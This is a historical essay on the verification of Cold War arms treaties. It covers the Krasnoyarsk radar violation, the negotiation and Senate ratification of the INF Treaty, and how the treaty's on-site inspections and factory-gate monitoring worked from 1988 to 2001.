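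In September 1987 Gorbachev let three members of the House of Representatives, all Democrats, visit the site with their advisers and a reporter. They walked through the unfinished buildings for several hours and took hundreds of photographs. They found poor workmanship and no protection against attack, and thought it very unlikely that the station could direct a missile defence. They said the station did not yet violate the treaty because it was not yet working, but the administration did not change its finding.

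Satellites had provided better evidence of the violation than the visit did. The treaty restricted where an early-warning radar stood and which way it faced, and satellite images showed both. The congressmen learned more from their visit about what the radar could do in a war, which was a separate question, and their impressions of the concrete made the violation look less serious than it was. On-site access had helped the Soviet hosts, probably because they chose the site, the date and the guests. An inspector with a right to return and to ask for documents might have learned more.

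Moscow stopped building the radar in October 1987 and later offered to dismantle it if Washington accepted the Soviet reading of the ABM Treaty. Washington refused, and said in 1988 that it would not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle it without conditions. On 23 October he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that the station was as large as an Egyptian pyramid and openly violated the ABM Treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to learn the whole truth about it. Later Soviet accounts said the site was chosen to save money, since a radar on the Arctic or Pacific edge of Siberia would have meant building on permafrost far from roads and power.

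Americans who had always expected the Soviet Union to cheat now had a confession. Moscow had broken a treaty and denied it for six years, including four under Gorbachev. On the simplest reading of the evidence, anyone who learns that a partner has cheated and lied should trust it less.

But the confession was also evidence of honesty. The September offer to dismantle the radar had already met the American demand, and a government that meant to go on cheating had no reason to volunteer a confession as well. The offer might have been an ordinary bargain, whereas the October speech exposed the Soviet government to embarrassment for no obvious return abroad. The speech did help Shevardnadze at home, where he was blaming decisions made before he took office and strengthening his hand against the military in front of a newly assertive parliament. It was therefore less damaging to him than it looked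 from Washington, and a weaker signal of honesty.

The most awkward part was Shevardnadze's excuse. If it was true, he had given foreign governments false assurances for years because his own military had kept him in ignorance. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish authenticity, or meaning well, from capacity, or being able to deliver, and the distinction fits this case almost exactly. After October 1989 an American official had better grounds to think that Shevardnadze meant what he said, but also to doubt that he knew what his generals were building. His apparent sincerity made it easier to negotiate with him, but his possible ignorance was a reason to ask for inspectors anyway.

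## How the INF Treaty's inspections were agreed

The Krasnoyarsk radar was enormous and fixed in place, so a satellite could find it. The SS-20, the Soviet missile that led to the INF talks, travelled on a large wheeled launcher. It could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, and the Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. By January 1985 there were at least 396 launchers at operational bases, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history its staff wrote for the Senate.

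NATO had no missile in Europe with range and accuracy similar to the SS-20's. Gottemoeller explains in *Looking Back* why this worried European governments. An American president could have answered an SS-20 attack with short-range weapons that did not reach Soviet territory, or with missiles based in the United States, which would have put American cities at risk. The Europeans feared that no president would take that risk for them. In December 1979 NATO therefore decided to put 572 American missiles in five European countries and, meanwhile, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Of the 572, 108 were to be Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, and the rest were to be slower cruise missiles.

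The Pershings alarmed Moscow most. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) gives Soviet estimates of their flight time as 5 to 8 minutes, and those of NATO's experts as 15 to 20. In September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite falsely indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Operators took 17 minutes to establish that the system had malfunctioned, by which time a Pershing could have landed (Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*). Moscow therefore had a strong military reason to want a treaty, whatever it thought of the Americans.

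### Counting missiles that move

American satellites could photograph SS-20 bases but could not see into the sheds where the launchers stood. Joseph Douglass, a security consultant who opposed the treaty, described the difficulty in Reason's *Trust But Verify*. Analysts counted sheds of a certain size and assumed that each held a launcher. Nobody in the West had seen the missile itself, only its canister. The Soviet Union had also tested the SS-20 largely at night and encrypted the data the missile sent back in flight, so even its range and payload were uncertain.

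In 1987 the Defense Department estimated that the Soviet Union had 441 SS-20 launchers with one missile each, but some agencies thought there might be as many as five missiles per launcher, so the true number could have been anywhere from 441 to 2,205. Moscow eventually declared about 650. Douglass even wondered whether the SS-20 existed at all. That was a poor guess, but he was right that the published figures looked more exact than they were.

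A complete ban is easier to monitor than a limit. Suppose that satellites have a one-in-ten chance of photographing any particular missile in a given week, and that analysts cannot tell one SS-20 from another. If a treaty bans the missile and the Soviet Union hides ten, the chance of photographing at least one is 65%, and a single clear picture proves a violation. If the treaty allows 33 missiles and there are 43, analysts would have to photograph 34 at once to prove a violation, which would practically never happen. A limit of 33 is close to what the two sides were discussing early in 1987, when each was to keep 100 warheads outside Europe and each SS-20 carried three. The United States wanted all the remaining Soviet missiles at a single base near Novosibirsk, partly because any missile seen elsewhere would then have been illegal.

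According to Gottemoeller, Reagan wanted an offer that fitted into one sentence and sounded like real disarmament. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested that the United States cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones, and he expected Moscow to refuse. Reagan announced this "zero option" in November 1981. No one proposed the ban because it would be easy to monitor.

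### From deadlock to separate talks

Moscow refused, since it would have been giving up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles that did not yet exist. In 1983 the Americans offered equal limits at any level up to 572 warheads, and in November they suggested 420. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had offered to cut the SS-20 launchers in Europe to about 140, which would also have carried 420 warheads. But he wanted that number to balance British and French nuclear forces, which would have left no room for any American missiles. When the first American missiles arrived that November, the Soviet delegation walked out. The talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office.

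Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that neither side would seek military superiority. They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Reagan would not give up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop a shield against missiles, but they did agree in principle on inspection. Shultz recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) that they had been "outdoing each other on the subject of verification", and that Gorbachev had pounded the table.

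After Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted on treating intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and SDI as one package. Marshal Akhromeyev repeated this in early February 1987 to a visiting American group that included Henry Kissinger, and the visitors told him that no progress was possible on that basis. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which has published summaries of the Soviet records, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him on 25 February to "untie" the package. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

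In April Shultz went to Moscow and pressed Gorbachev to include shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev agreed and accepted the loss of 239 new Oka missiles, although Soviet officials said their range was only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. When Shultz raised verification, Gorbachev offered more inspection than the American side was ready for. In June the Soviet Union formally accepted inspections of the places where it made and stored the missiles, and in July it agreed to eliminate both classes of missile everywhere, including Asia.

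### Washington asks for less

Gorbachev was answering an American proposal of 12 March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, about 200 inspectors from each side would live in the other's country, at six to fourteen places where it made, stored or deployed the missiles. Either side could demand to visit any other suspected site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official conceded that in principle the Soviets could ask to see the CIA's headquarters. He did not expect them to, because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's and Moscow had more to lose.

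Few American officials believed that Moscow would accept all this. Shultz remarked that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Senator Pete Wilson of California, which had many weapons plants, supported inspection but called it a "hellish problem". Senator Dale Bumpers said that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private American plants, though Pentagon officials doubted that a law was needed. Perle replied that the United States would learn more than it gave away, because the Soviet Union was much more closed.

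In August Reagan approved a much narrower proposal, officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*). The United States would no longer ask to station inspectors at Soviet missile plants, and it would sharply limit visits to suspected sites, known as challenge inspections. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications) and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear warheads) wanted to ban these inspections wherever visitors might see intelligence equipment or weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspections near their own sensitive bases.

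A cynical reading is that Washington had asked for wide access only because it expected Moscow to refuse. Perle had proposed the zero option with the same expectation. Officials also gave a more respectable reason for the change, saying that a worldwide ban needed less checking because the Soviet Union would have to destroy the plants that assembled and maintained the missiles. That could justify giving up resident inspectors, but it does not explain why the agencies wanted to exempt places according to what Americans had to hide there. The officials themselves said that opposition from the agencies and allies was the main cause of the change.

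The retreat is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. In March officials compared losses and judged that Moscow would lose more from mutual inspection. By August the agencies were focused on their own losses, which a larger Soviet loss would not have made up for. The National Security Archive traces the treaty's inspections to the March proposal, and many of them do come from it, but the treaty did not include the right to go anywhere. Moscow had for decades called inspection a cover for spying, and American agencies had much the same worry when they faced Soviet visitors.

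On 14 September Reagan nevertheless announced that he was proposing the most stringent verification of any arms agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Stringent Rules to Verify Nuclear Arms Pact*. The proposal for resident inspectors returned before the signing. The treaty allowed the SS-25, a long-range missile, but its first stage looked much like the SS-20's, so the Americans wanted to watch the gates of the plant that assembled it. In late October 36 issues remained open, according to Rowny, an adviser to Reagan on arms control. The final treaty let each side inspect declared sites at short notice and watch one factory gate, but neither had the right to visit undeclared sites on suspicion.

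### Did Gorbachev trust Reagan?

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection was an act of trust, because it exposed him to harm that he did not expect Reagan to inflict. They think Gorbachev came to see Reagan differently after Geneva and especially after Reykjavik. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy aide, wrote that Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan among his advisers as he had before. Gorbachev thought that Reagan wanted peace but that the hardliners in Washington still wanted nuclear superiority. He then stopped linking a deal on the missiles to SDI, accepted inspection and agreed to the worldwide ban, though Washington offered no equal concession in return.

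Their distinction between authenticity and capacity explains why these moves were risky even if Reagan meant well. His party had lost control of the Senate in November 1986, and he was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. So he might not have been able to deliver the agreement on long-range weapons that Gorbachev wanted next. If the negotiations failed, Gorbachev would have had to explain his concessions to colleagues who had always thought the Americans were hostile.

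Wheeler and colleagues also explain why Gorbachev continued without equal concessions, pointing to the Reagan administration's restraint. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, recalled that the administration did not try to undermine the Soviet system, let other quarrels stop the arms talks, or boast in public when Moscow gave way. A government can learn something about its rival from such restraint, since a rival bent on exploiting concessions would have been tempted to do these things.

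The documents from 1987 only partly support this account. Yakovlev's February memorandum made the strongest case for separating the missiles, and in the National Security Archive's summary, that case did not rest on trust in Reagan. Yakovlev argued that right-wing forces were running the administration, that the scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major initiative could produce any agreement before he left office. He added that it would distract Europeans from the Soviet nuclear tests about to resume. In Wheeler and colleagues' account, Reagan's weakness was a danger that Gorbachev accepted because he trusted Reagan. Yakovlev saw it as a reason to hurry, and his reasoning would apply even to a leader who trusted nobody in Washington.

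Memoirs are also uncertain evidence. In 1996 Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but two days after the meeting he had told the Politburo that the conversation was "good but empty" and complained that Shultz only wanted concessions. The Politburo record may be misleading too, since Gorbachev apparently did not tell his colleagues then what he had offered on shorter-range missiles. He formally put the offer to them only in July, after NATO had adopted the same position. If he was hiding a concession, he had reason to sound tough about the American side. His silence does support one part of the argument, that he was taking a political risk at home.

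### Weakness, spare warheads and the Senate

A common rival explanation is that the failing Soviet economy would have forced any leader to concede. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic decline made it easier for Gorbachev to win support, but they argue that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have continued the confrontation. Such claims are hard to test, but Khrushchev offers a real comparison, since he refused inspectors for fear that they would see how weak the country was. Economic weakness can explain why a government wants to spend less on weapons, but it also gives that government a reason to keep inspectors out.

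Other scholars, including Kydd, argue that the concessions carried little risk because Soviet long-range nuclear weapons still protected the country. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846, but each side kept more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Wheeler and colleagues reply that vulnerability depends on how leaders perceive it, and that some Soviet officers saw real danger. Akhromeyev, for example, accused his own ambassador of treason over the Stockholm inspections.

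The officers who felt exposed were not the ones who trusted Reagan, which weakens this answer. Under Wheeler and colleagues' definition, it matters whether Gorbachev himself felt exposed. Chernyaev said that one of Gorbachev's motives was a belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. That belief was trust if it rested on Reagan's character but reliance on deterrence if it rested on 10,000 warheads, and Chernyaev's remark is consistent with either.

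Such considerations can reduce the trust a government needs before it signs. With inspections that caught 90% of cheating and exposed secrets worth 0.5, the model government would sign only if it put the probability of the other side's good faith above 0.44. If the treaty also removes the missiles the government fears most, its gain might rise from 3 to 6, and if its remaining warheads deter cheating or limit the damage, the average loss from cheating might fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The threshold would then fall to (0.5 + 0.5)/(6 + 0.5), or about 0.15. Gorbachev may therefore have needed only a little trust to sign, and perhaps not a large improvement in his opinion of Reagan.

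Another explanation is that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without inspections. Reagan needed the votes of two thirds of the senators, many of whom distrusted Moscow, and Gorbachev needed a treaty that would survive the vote. Wheeler and colleagues largely concede this, writing that even if the leaders trusted each other, neither could have won over the sceptics in his own government without strict verification. This explains well why Washington demanded inspections, but not why Moscow decided they were worth accepting after refusing them for four decades.

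Greiner makes a bolder claim for trust, writing that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two leaders had not come to trust one another. But most of his essay explains why distrust lasted so long. He describes planners who treated a one per cent chance of a threat as a certainty, and both governments' habit of making nuclear threats to appear resolute. This shows how unusual the treaty was, and planners of that kind would never have signed it. However, Greiner relies on Wheeler and colleagues' work for the claim that the leaders trusted each other, so his essay is not independent support for it.

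The record of 1987 best supports a modest version of their argument. Gorbachev's better opinion of Reagan probably made him willing to keep conceding when Washington offered little in return, and a more suspicious leader might have stopped in April. Trust is less likely to have been necessary for the inspections themselves, since he had already accepted inspection in Stockholm before Reykjavik and could expect a good military bargain.

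### The ratification debate

Reagan had told Americans for years that Moscow broke its agreements. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from February 1987, he referred to four reports to Congress that together showed a continuing pattern of Soviet violations. Ten months later he asked the Senate to approve a new treaty with the Soviet Union. The White House's *Organizing for the INF Ratification Effort* (1987) set up a group under two of his senior aides to prepare for the hearings.

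Some conservatives thought inspection would not matter because nobody would act on the results. In *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, Robin Ranger (1987) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, gave the example of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion in the 1930s. British officials measured the ship and found it at least 10% heavier than the naval treaty of 1922 allowed. They considered protesting but decided against it because Britain was trying to improve relations with Italy.

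Ranger wanted each stage of the American reductions to require a presidential finding that Moscow was complying, endorsed by two thirds of the Senate. He was right that detection deters only if a response follows. But under his scheme, 34 senators who assumed that the Soviet Union always cheated could have halted the treaty without any evidence, which is close to what Krass had feared.

Douglass thought inspectors would look in the wrong places, because Moscow could build missiles in factories they had no right to enter, or hide SS-20s in SS-25 sheds, which were only three metres longer. Ranger cited a CIA report that on-site inspection would bring "only very modest improvements" in counting deployed mobile missiles. Both points were valid but limited, and the American retreat in August had strengthened Douglass's, since inspectors would have no right to visit undeclared sites.

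Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the arms control agency, supported the treaty but thought inspection was oversold. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, he argued that after years of propaganda about Soviet cheating, Reagan had needed on-site inspection to make his treaty look better than earlier ones. Halsted thought the real safeguard was that Moscow had no reason to cheat by hiding SS-20s, since the SS-25 could reach all the same targets and no treaty in force limited how many the Soviet Union could build. Douglass had thought the Soviet Union could use the SS-25 to hide SS-20s.

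Halsted also feared that a clean inspection might reduce confidence, because suspicious Americans would conclude that Moscow had moved the evidence. Suppose an official is 60% sure that the Soviet Union is complying, and a satellite photograph cuts this to 30%. Inspectors find nothing, but the official thinks a cheat could clear the site in time four times out of five. By Bayes' rule, his confidence rises only to 35%. Halsted was therefore wrong to blame the inspection for the loss of confidence, which came from the photograph, but right that the inspection would not fully restore it.

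Shultz answered the critics by lowering the standard. He told the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were enough to make verification effective. In a briefing paper for the Moscow summit of May 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the administration claimed that the checks would increase confidence in the treaty, make violations riskier and detect them in time to respond. None of these aims required inspectors to find every hidden missile. To be useful, a secret force would also have needed trained crews, spare parts and somewhere to maintain its launchers, and because the ban was complete, a sighting of any of its missiles would have been enough to show a violation.

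According to the State Department historians' *Milestones*, opponents delayed the treaty but could not stop it. In May 1988 Shultz and Shevardnadze had to settle nine technical disputes over the inspections before the Senate would vote. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. The five who voted against it included Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, co-author of *The Arms Control Delusion*.

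The previous year the Senate had voted 93 to 2 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation and that Moscow should dismantle it. More than 80 senators must have supported both that resolution and the treaty. When they approved the treaty, they were relying on inspectors, satellites and the thousands of American warheads it left in place, since they can hardly have trusted the Soviet government to keep its word.

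## How the INF Treaty's inspections worked, 1988 to 2001

The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, when Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification papers in the Kremlin, and from 1 July each side could send inspectors to the other. Hardly anyone had done such work before. States carried out five inspections in the first year of the Stockholm agreement, while the INF Treaty allowed the two countries more than 340 in its first year.

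Harahan describes how the Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in early 1988 with about forty people in a vacant Coast Guard office. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been an army attaché in Moscow. The FBI chose one of his three deputies to handle counterintelligence, because the agency would also have to escort Soviet inspectors around American bases. That spring its teams rehearsed inspections at the 31 American sites, with the mock inspectors speaking Russian. In Moscow, the Defence Ministry's new Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, under General Vladimir Medvedev, carried out inspections, escorted American inspectors and exchanged official messages with its counterpart in Washington.

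The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Kind | What inspectors checked | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The declared numbers at each site | 1 July to 29 August 1988 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | Until the end of May 1991 |
| Closeout | That an emptied site really was empty | Within 60 days of notice that it had closed |
| Short-notice | Any declared base or depot, open or closed | 20 a year to 1991, 15 a year to 1996, 10 a year to 2001 |
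| Portal monitoring | Whatever left the gates of one factory | Around the clock, for up to 13 years |

### Counting what each side declared

Before any visits, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment. The list included the coordinates of every site, the dimensions and photographs of every type of missile, and diagrams marking the area inspectors could enter. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 133 Soviet and 34 American sites, perhaps because it counts a depot once for each class of missile held there. The two sides updated the lists every six months and reported each movement of missiles between updates.

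During the 60-day baseline round, twenty American teams of up to ten people made 114 visits, covering every Soviet site except the factory at Votkinsk, where resident inspectors were moving in. Soviet teams made 31 baseline inspections in Western Europe and the United States. Together the two sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two lists had contained in June. The difference may be due to the destruction of missiles, which had begun in July.

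Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold the smallest item the treaty covered, but nothing smaller. In May 1988, Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed which missile stages and equipment would set that limit. One team from each side then went to the other's destruction sites, picked a missile of each type at random and measured it. All later inspectors used those measurements. The rule eased the conflict between transparency and security because a host could keep its documents and small equipment out of sight, but not a missile.

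The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s, and the baseline inspections supported that figure for the declared sites. If the highest American estimate had been right, more than 1,500 other missiles would have been at undeclared sites, which the baseline inspectors did not visit. To rule that out, the United States still depended on satellites and on the argument that so large a force could not stay hidden.

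### From notice to signed report

The first American inspection took place at Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus. At least sixteen hours before the team landed, the centre in Washington had to send Moscow the team's arrival time and the names of its members, but not its destination. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps and his team reached Moscow on the morning of 1 July. A Soviet escort team under Colonel Ivan Abrosimov met them at the airport and stayed with them throughout.

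Kelley had to wait at least four hours before he could name the site. After he named Rechitsa, the Soviet side had nine hours to get the Americans there, which it did by plane and bus. The base commander briefed them for about an hour, showing them a diagram of the site, giving the exact number of treaty items present and warning them about safety hazards. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on 2 July. The team could have stayed for 24 hours but finished in about eight.

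Kelley then wrote a factual report, as required, in English and Russian. It recorded the type of inspection, the site's name and the numbers of missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment. He and Abrosimov signed two copies, one for each side, and the Americans returned to Moscow the same day. Inspectors left any judgment to the governments. After inspecting a plant in Sverdlovsk later that month, another American team leader told Soviet reporters that the treaty did not allow him to comment on the results.

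Rechitsa was a baseline visit, but short-notice inspections followed the same timetable. Medvedev described that timetable to the Soviet army newspaper in August 1989, nearly a year after the baseline round had ended. The main difference was that inspectors could now choose any declared base or depot, including one that had closed. The treaty's inspection protocol also required the host to stop moving treaty missiles and launchers out of the chosen site within an hour of learning the team's choice.

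A cheating country would therefore have had its best opportunity earlier, when it knew that a team was coming but not which site it would inspect. The country would have had to empty every hiding place each time a team gave notice of a visit. Convoys leaving closed bases a few hours before each inspection would have looked suspicious if satellites had seen them.

The yearly quotas were small, however. Suppose Moscow had put a few missiles back into one closed base and left them there, and the Americans chose 20 of the 130 sites at random. The chance of a visit to that base would have been 15% in one year and 39% over the first three years. By 2001, after 185 visits, it would have been 78%. If Moscow had used three bases, the chance of a visit to at least one of them in the first year would have been 40%. These odds might deter a government that had much to lose and little to gain from a few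 extra missiles, but random visits would not have quickly confirmed that a particular base had none.

### Destroying the missiles

Neither side could destroy a missile without the other's inspectors present. The treaty let the Soviet Union destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and it fired 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia. It blew up the rest at Kapustin Yar on the lower Volga, where the first Soviet elimination took place on 22 July 1988. At other sites Soviet soldiers cut up the launch vehicles. The United States burned the motors of its Pershings in fixed stands and crushed the casings. It cut up its cruise missiles at an air base in Arizona.

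The United States eliminated its first missiles under the treaty on 8 September 1988 at an ammunition plant in Marshall, Texas. Vice President George Bush attended, along with several hundred others. Nikolai Shabalin, the senior Soviet inspector, spoke after him and said that the world was by no means doomed to a nuclear arms race.

The Soviet Union had a thousand more missiles to destroy, so equal steps would not have kept the two forces in balance. The treaty instead set equal limits on what remained, which Richter calls reciprocity of results. By the end of the 29th month, each side's deployed launchers for intermediate-range missiles had to be able to carry no more than 171 warheads in total. Each SS-20 carried three, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 57 SS-20 launchers deployed. Both sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months and everything else within three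 years. The United States destroyed its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May. The Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20s on 12 May and destroyed its last launchers and transport vehicles on 28 May, a few days before the deadline.

Watching a missile explode gave inspectors the strongest evidence the regime produced, because they did not have to trust anyone about that missile. But they did not see the nuclear warheads destroyed. Richter points out that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads, and only required each side to remove them before destroying the missiles. Each government could keep the nuclear material and use it in other weapons.

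As the bases emptied, inspectors visited them to confirm that they had closed. The work was often gruelling. In late summer 1988 a team under Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan watched the destruction of missiles in Kazakhstan and Siberia, and on 1 October it inspected a former SS-12 base near the Pacific coast. The whole trip covered more than 37,000 kilometres in five weeks. The base inspection was optional, because a site counted as closed after 60 days even if no one inspected it. Yet both sides inspected every site that the other declared closed.

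By May 1991 American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to Major General Robert Parker, who had succeeded Lajoie as director.

### Two factory gates

The Americans had wanted to watch the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, because it still assembled the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The two missiles also left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The length of the second stage, 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, helped to distinguish the missiles inside their closed canisters.

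American inspectors could live at the gate but could not enter the plant. They could measure and weigh the wagons and X-ray the missiles inside, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look in. Eight openings would have been a weak check by themselves. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and ten were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one were disguised, the chance would be 10%. Washington therefore regarded the X-ray machine, CargoScan, as essential.

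The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but the Soviet Union still wanted to monitor an American plant. It was given the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II and became the only American defence plant with Soviet inspectors permanently at its gates. Hercules was a private firm with other military contracts, and the plant was still making rocket motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the fenced area every week. A Washington Post headline that June described the missile maker as unhappy that the Russians were coming, but Lajoie praised the company for its cooperation after what Harahan calls a difficult start.

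Both groups started work in the first week of July 1988. Colonel Anatoly Samarin's 22 inspectors reached Utah on 2 July and waited until the 5th to begin, out of respect for the American holiday. They watched the gates in 24-hour shifts, walked the two-mile fence and measured large loads with a tape and a fixed rod. The treaty allowed them to use X-ray equipment, as it did the Americans, but they chose not to. The US government built them a $1.6 million apartment complex in a nearby town, with a swimming pool and a tennis court. Local clubs, churches and businesses invited the inspectors to speak, and the inspectors particularly enjoyed sports events. But they could not visit private homes, and American escorts went with them to every event.

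Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people, and the Americans stayed at first in a hotel 15 kilometres from the plant. Most of the 30 inspectors, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks, worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. A few military officers led them. In January 1989 ten American cargo flights brought furniture and equipment to the nearest large airfield, where it was minus 38 degrees Fahrenheit, and Soviet crews helped unload them. Soviet builders put up three dormitories and an office in a compound of about two and a half acres beside the gate.

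Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, wrote that the inspectors could leave the compound only under escort and had to ask a day ahead, and that the answer was often no. Like everyone else, she took twelve-hour shifts watching the gate. She called living so deep inside Russia "the adventure of all adventures". The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages between the American inspectors, who were mostly men, and the young women the Soviets had hired as interpreters.

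### The quarrel over the X-ray machine

CargoScan took longer to install than anything else at Votkinsk. Soviet officials had to approve its documents, and Soviet engineers had to put up its building and a shielding wall. The modules were in place by November 1989. On 21 December the two governments signed a detailed agreement on inspection procedures that included rules for the machine. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready.

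In late February Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the December agreement already covered these points. On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans X-ray it. The two sides agreed to keep it in a shed inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while they consulted their governments.

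On the evening of 9 March the Soviet side said it would take the wagon away. Peterson protested, had the wagon photographed and asked to look inside the canister, which the Soviet side opened for him. Two more wagons left the same day after only a manual check. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Each government then sent a delegation to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. By the end of March the Americans were using the machine.

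Harahan does not explain why the tapes worried Soviet officials. The SS-25 was among their newest missiles, and they probably did not want American analysts to be able to study a recorded image of every one that left the factory. If so, the trade-off between transparency and security had arisen again, even though both sides had already accepted the treaty. The recordings that helped the Americans look for banned missiles could also reveal too much about permitted ones.

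The dispute can support either side of the argument about trust. The Americans had found no banned missile at the gate in twenty months, yet the secretary of state still protested over two wagons. But the two governments settled this serious dispute in about three weeks, and the inspectors kept working throughout. It probably helped that the Soviets had opened the canister, which let Peterson see that the first wagon held no SS-20.

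### The missiles that were not on the list

The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-23, the Oka missile that Gorbachev had agreed to give up in 1987, on 27 October 1989 at Saryozek in Kazakhstan, while an American team watched. In early 1990 it emerged that the East German, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian armies had several dozen more, which Moscow had supplied without telling Washington.

The treaty covered only Soviet and American missiles, so it mattered who owned these. According to Richter, Moscow had wanted a treaty with more parties, so that it would also bind West Germany, which had its own Pershing IA missiles, but Washington insisted on an agreement between the two superpowers alone. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, broke the deadlock by promising to scrap the Pershings. Washington's insistence gave Soviet officials a legal argument that the treaty did not cover their allies'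 missiles.

The argument did not excuse their silence. The West German missiles were well known, and Kohl had publicly promised to destroy them, but Washington could not ask for a similar promise about missiles it did not know existed. The US arms control agency considered the matter serious enough to send Congress a separate report on it in September 1991. The East European governments later chose to scrap their missiles, but INF inspectors had no right to check that they had.

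Inspections could work properly and still miss missiles. In July 1988, Kelley took a team to Hranice in Czechoslovakia, where a Soviet SS-12 unit had been based. A Czechoslovak army unit had since moved into the barracks. The Americans checked the buildings, the vehicles and the former launch positions. A reporter from the Prague newspaper *Rudé právo* wrote that they could convince themselves that all the banned equipment had gone. That may well have been true of Hranice, but the visit gave the Americans no right to look for missiles on other Czechoslovak army bases.

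### Trust at the gate and trust in the capital

Nearly all the participants who left accounts describe good relations. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a US Coast Guard linguist on 34 inspections, expected formality and was surprised at how far the Soviet side went to satisfy her team. Colonel Douglas Englund, the first American commander at Votkinsk, invited local officials and their families to the opening of the new buildings in June 1989, and more than 200 people came. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, told the guests that conscientiously fulfilling one treaty "breeds trust".

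These people had reasons to speak well of the inspections. Ambassadors and inspectors rarely complain about their hosts at an opening ceremony or in a television interview. Lajoie commissioned Harahan's book, which the inspection agency published after a long review inside the US government. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that nobody had complained that inspections compromised their security, which seems at odds with the Soviet objections at Votkinsk. When Colonel Vyacheslav Lebedev arrived in California on 1 July 1988, he told American reporters that the treaty was creating a new atmosphere of trust, but his men had not yet inspected anything.

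The most convincing evidence is how inspectors behaved when something looked wrong. Stephen Boyd, an American escort officer, described a visit to an air base in Arizona where the Soviet team found training missiles that did not match one another, and missile canisters 20 inches shorter than in the official photographs. A suspicious inspector could have reported that the Americans had an undeclared type of missile. The Soviet inspectors asked questions for about an hour, listened to the explanation and noted in their report that the trainers differed, without alleging a breach. Krass had feared that each side would read every oddity as proof of cheating, but in this case, at least, the inspectors gave their hosts the benefit of the doubt. As an American, Boyd had less reason than a Soviet officer to make the Soviet inspectors look good.

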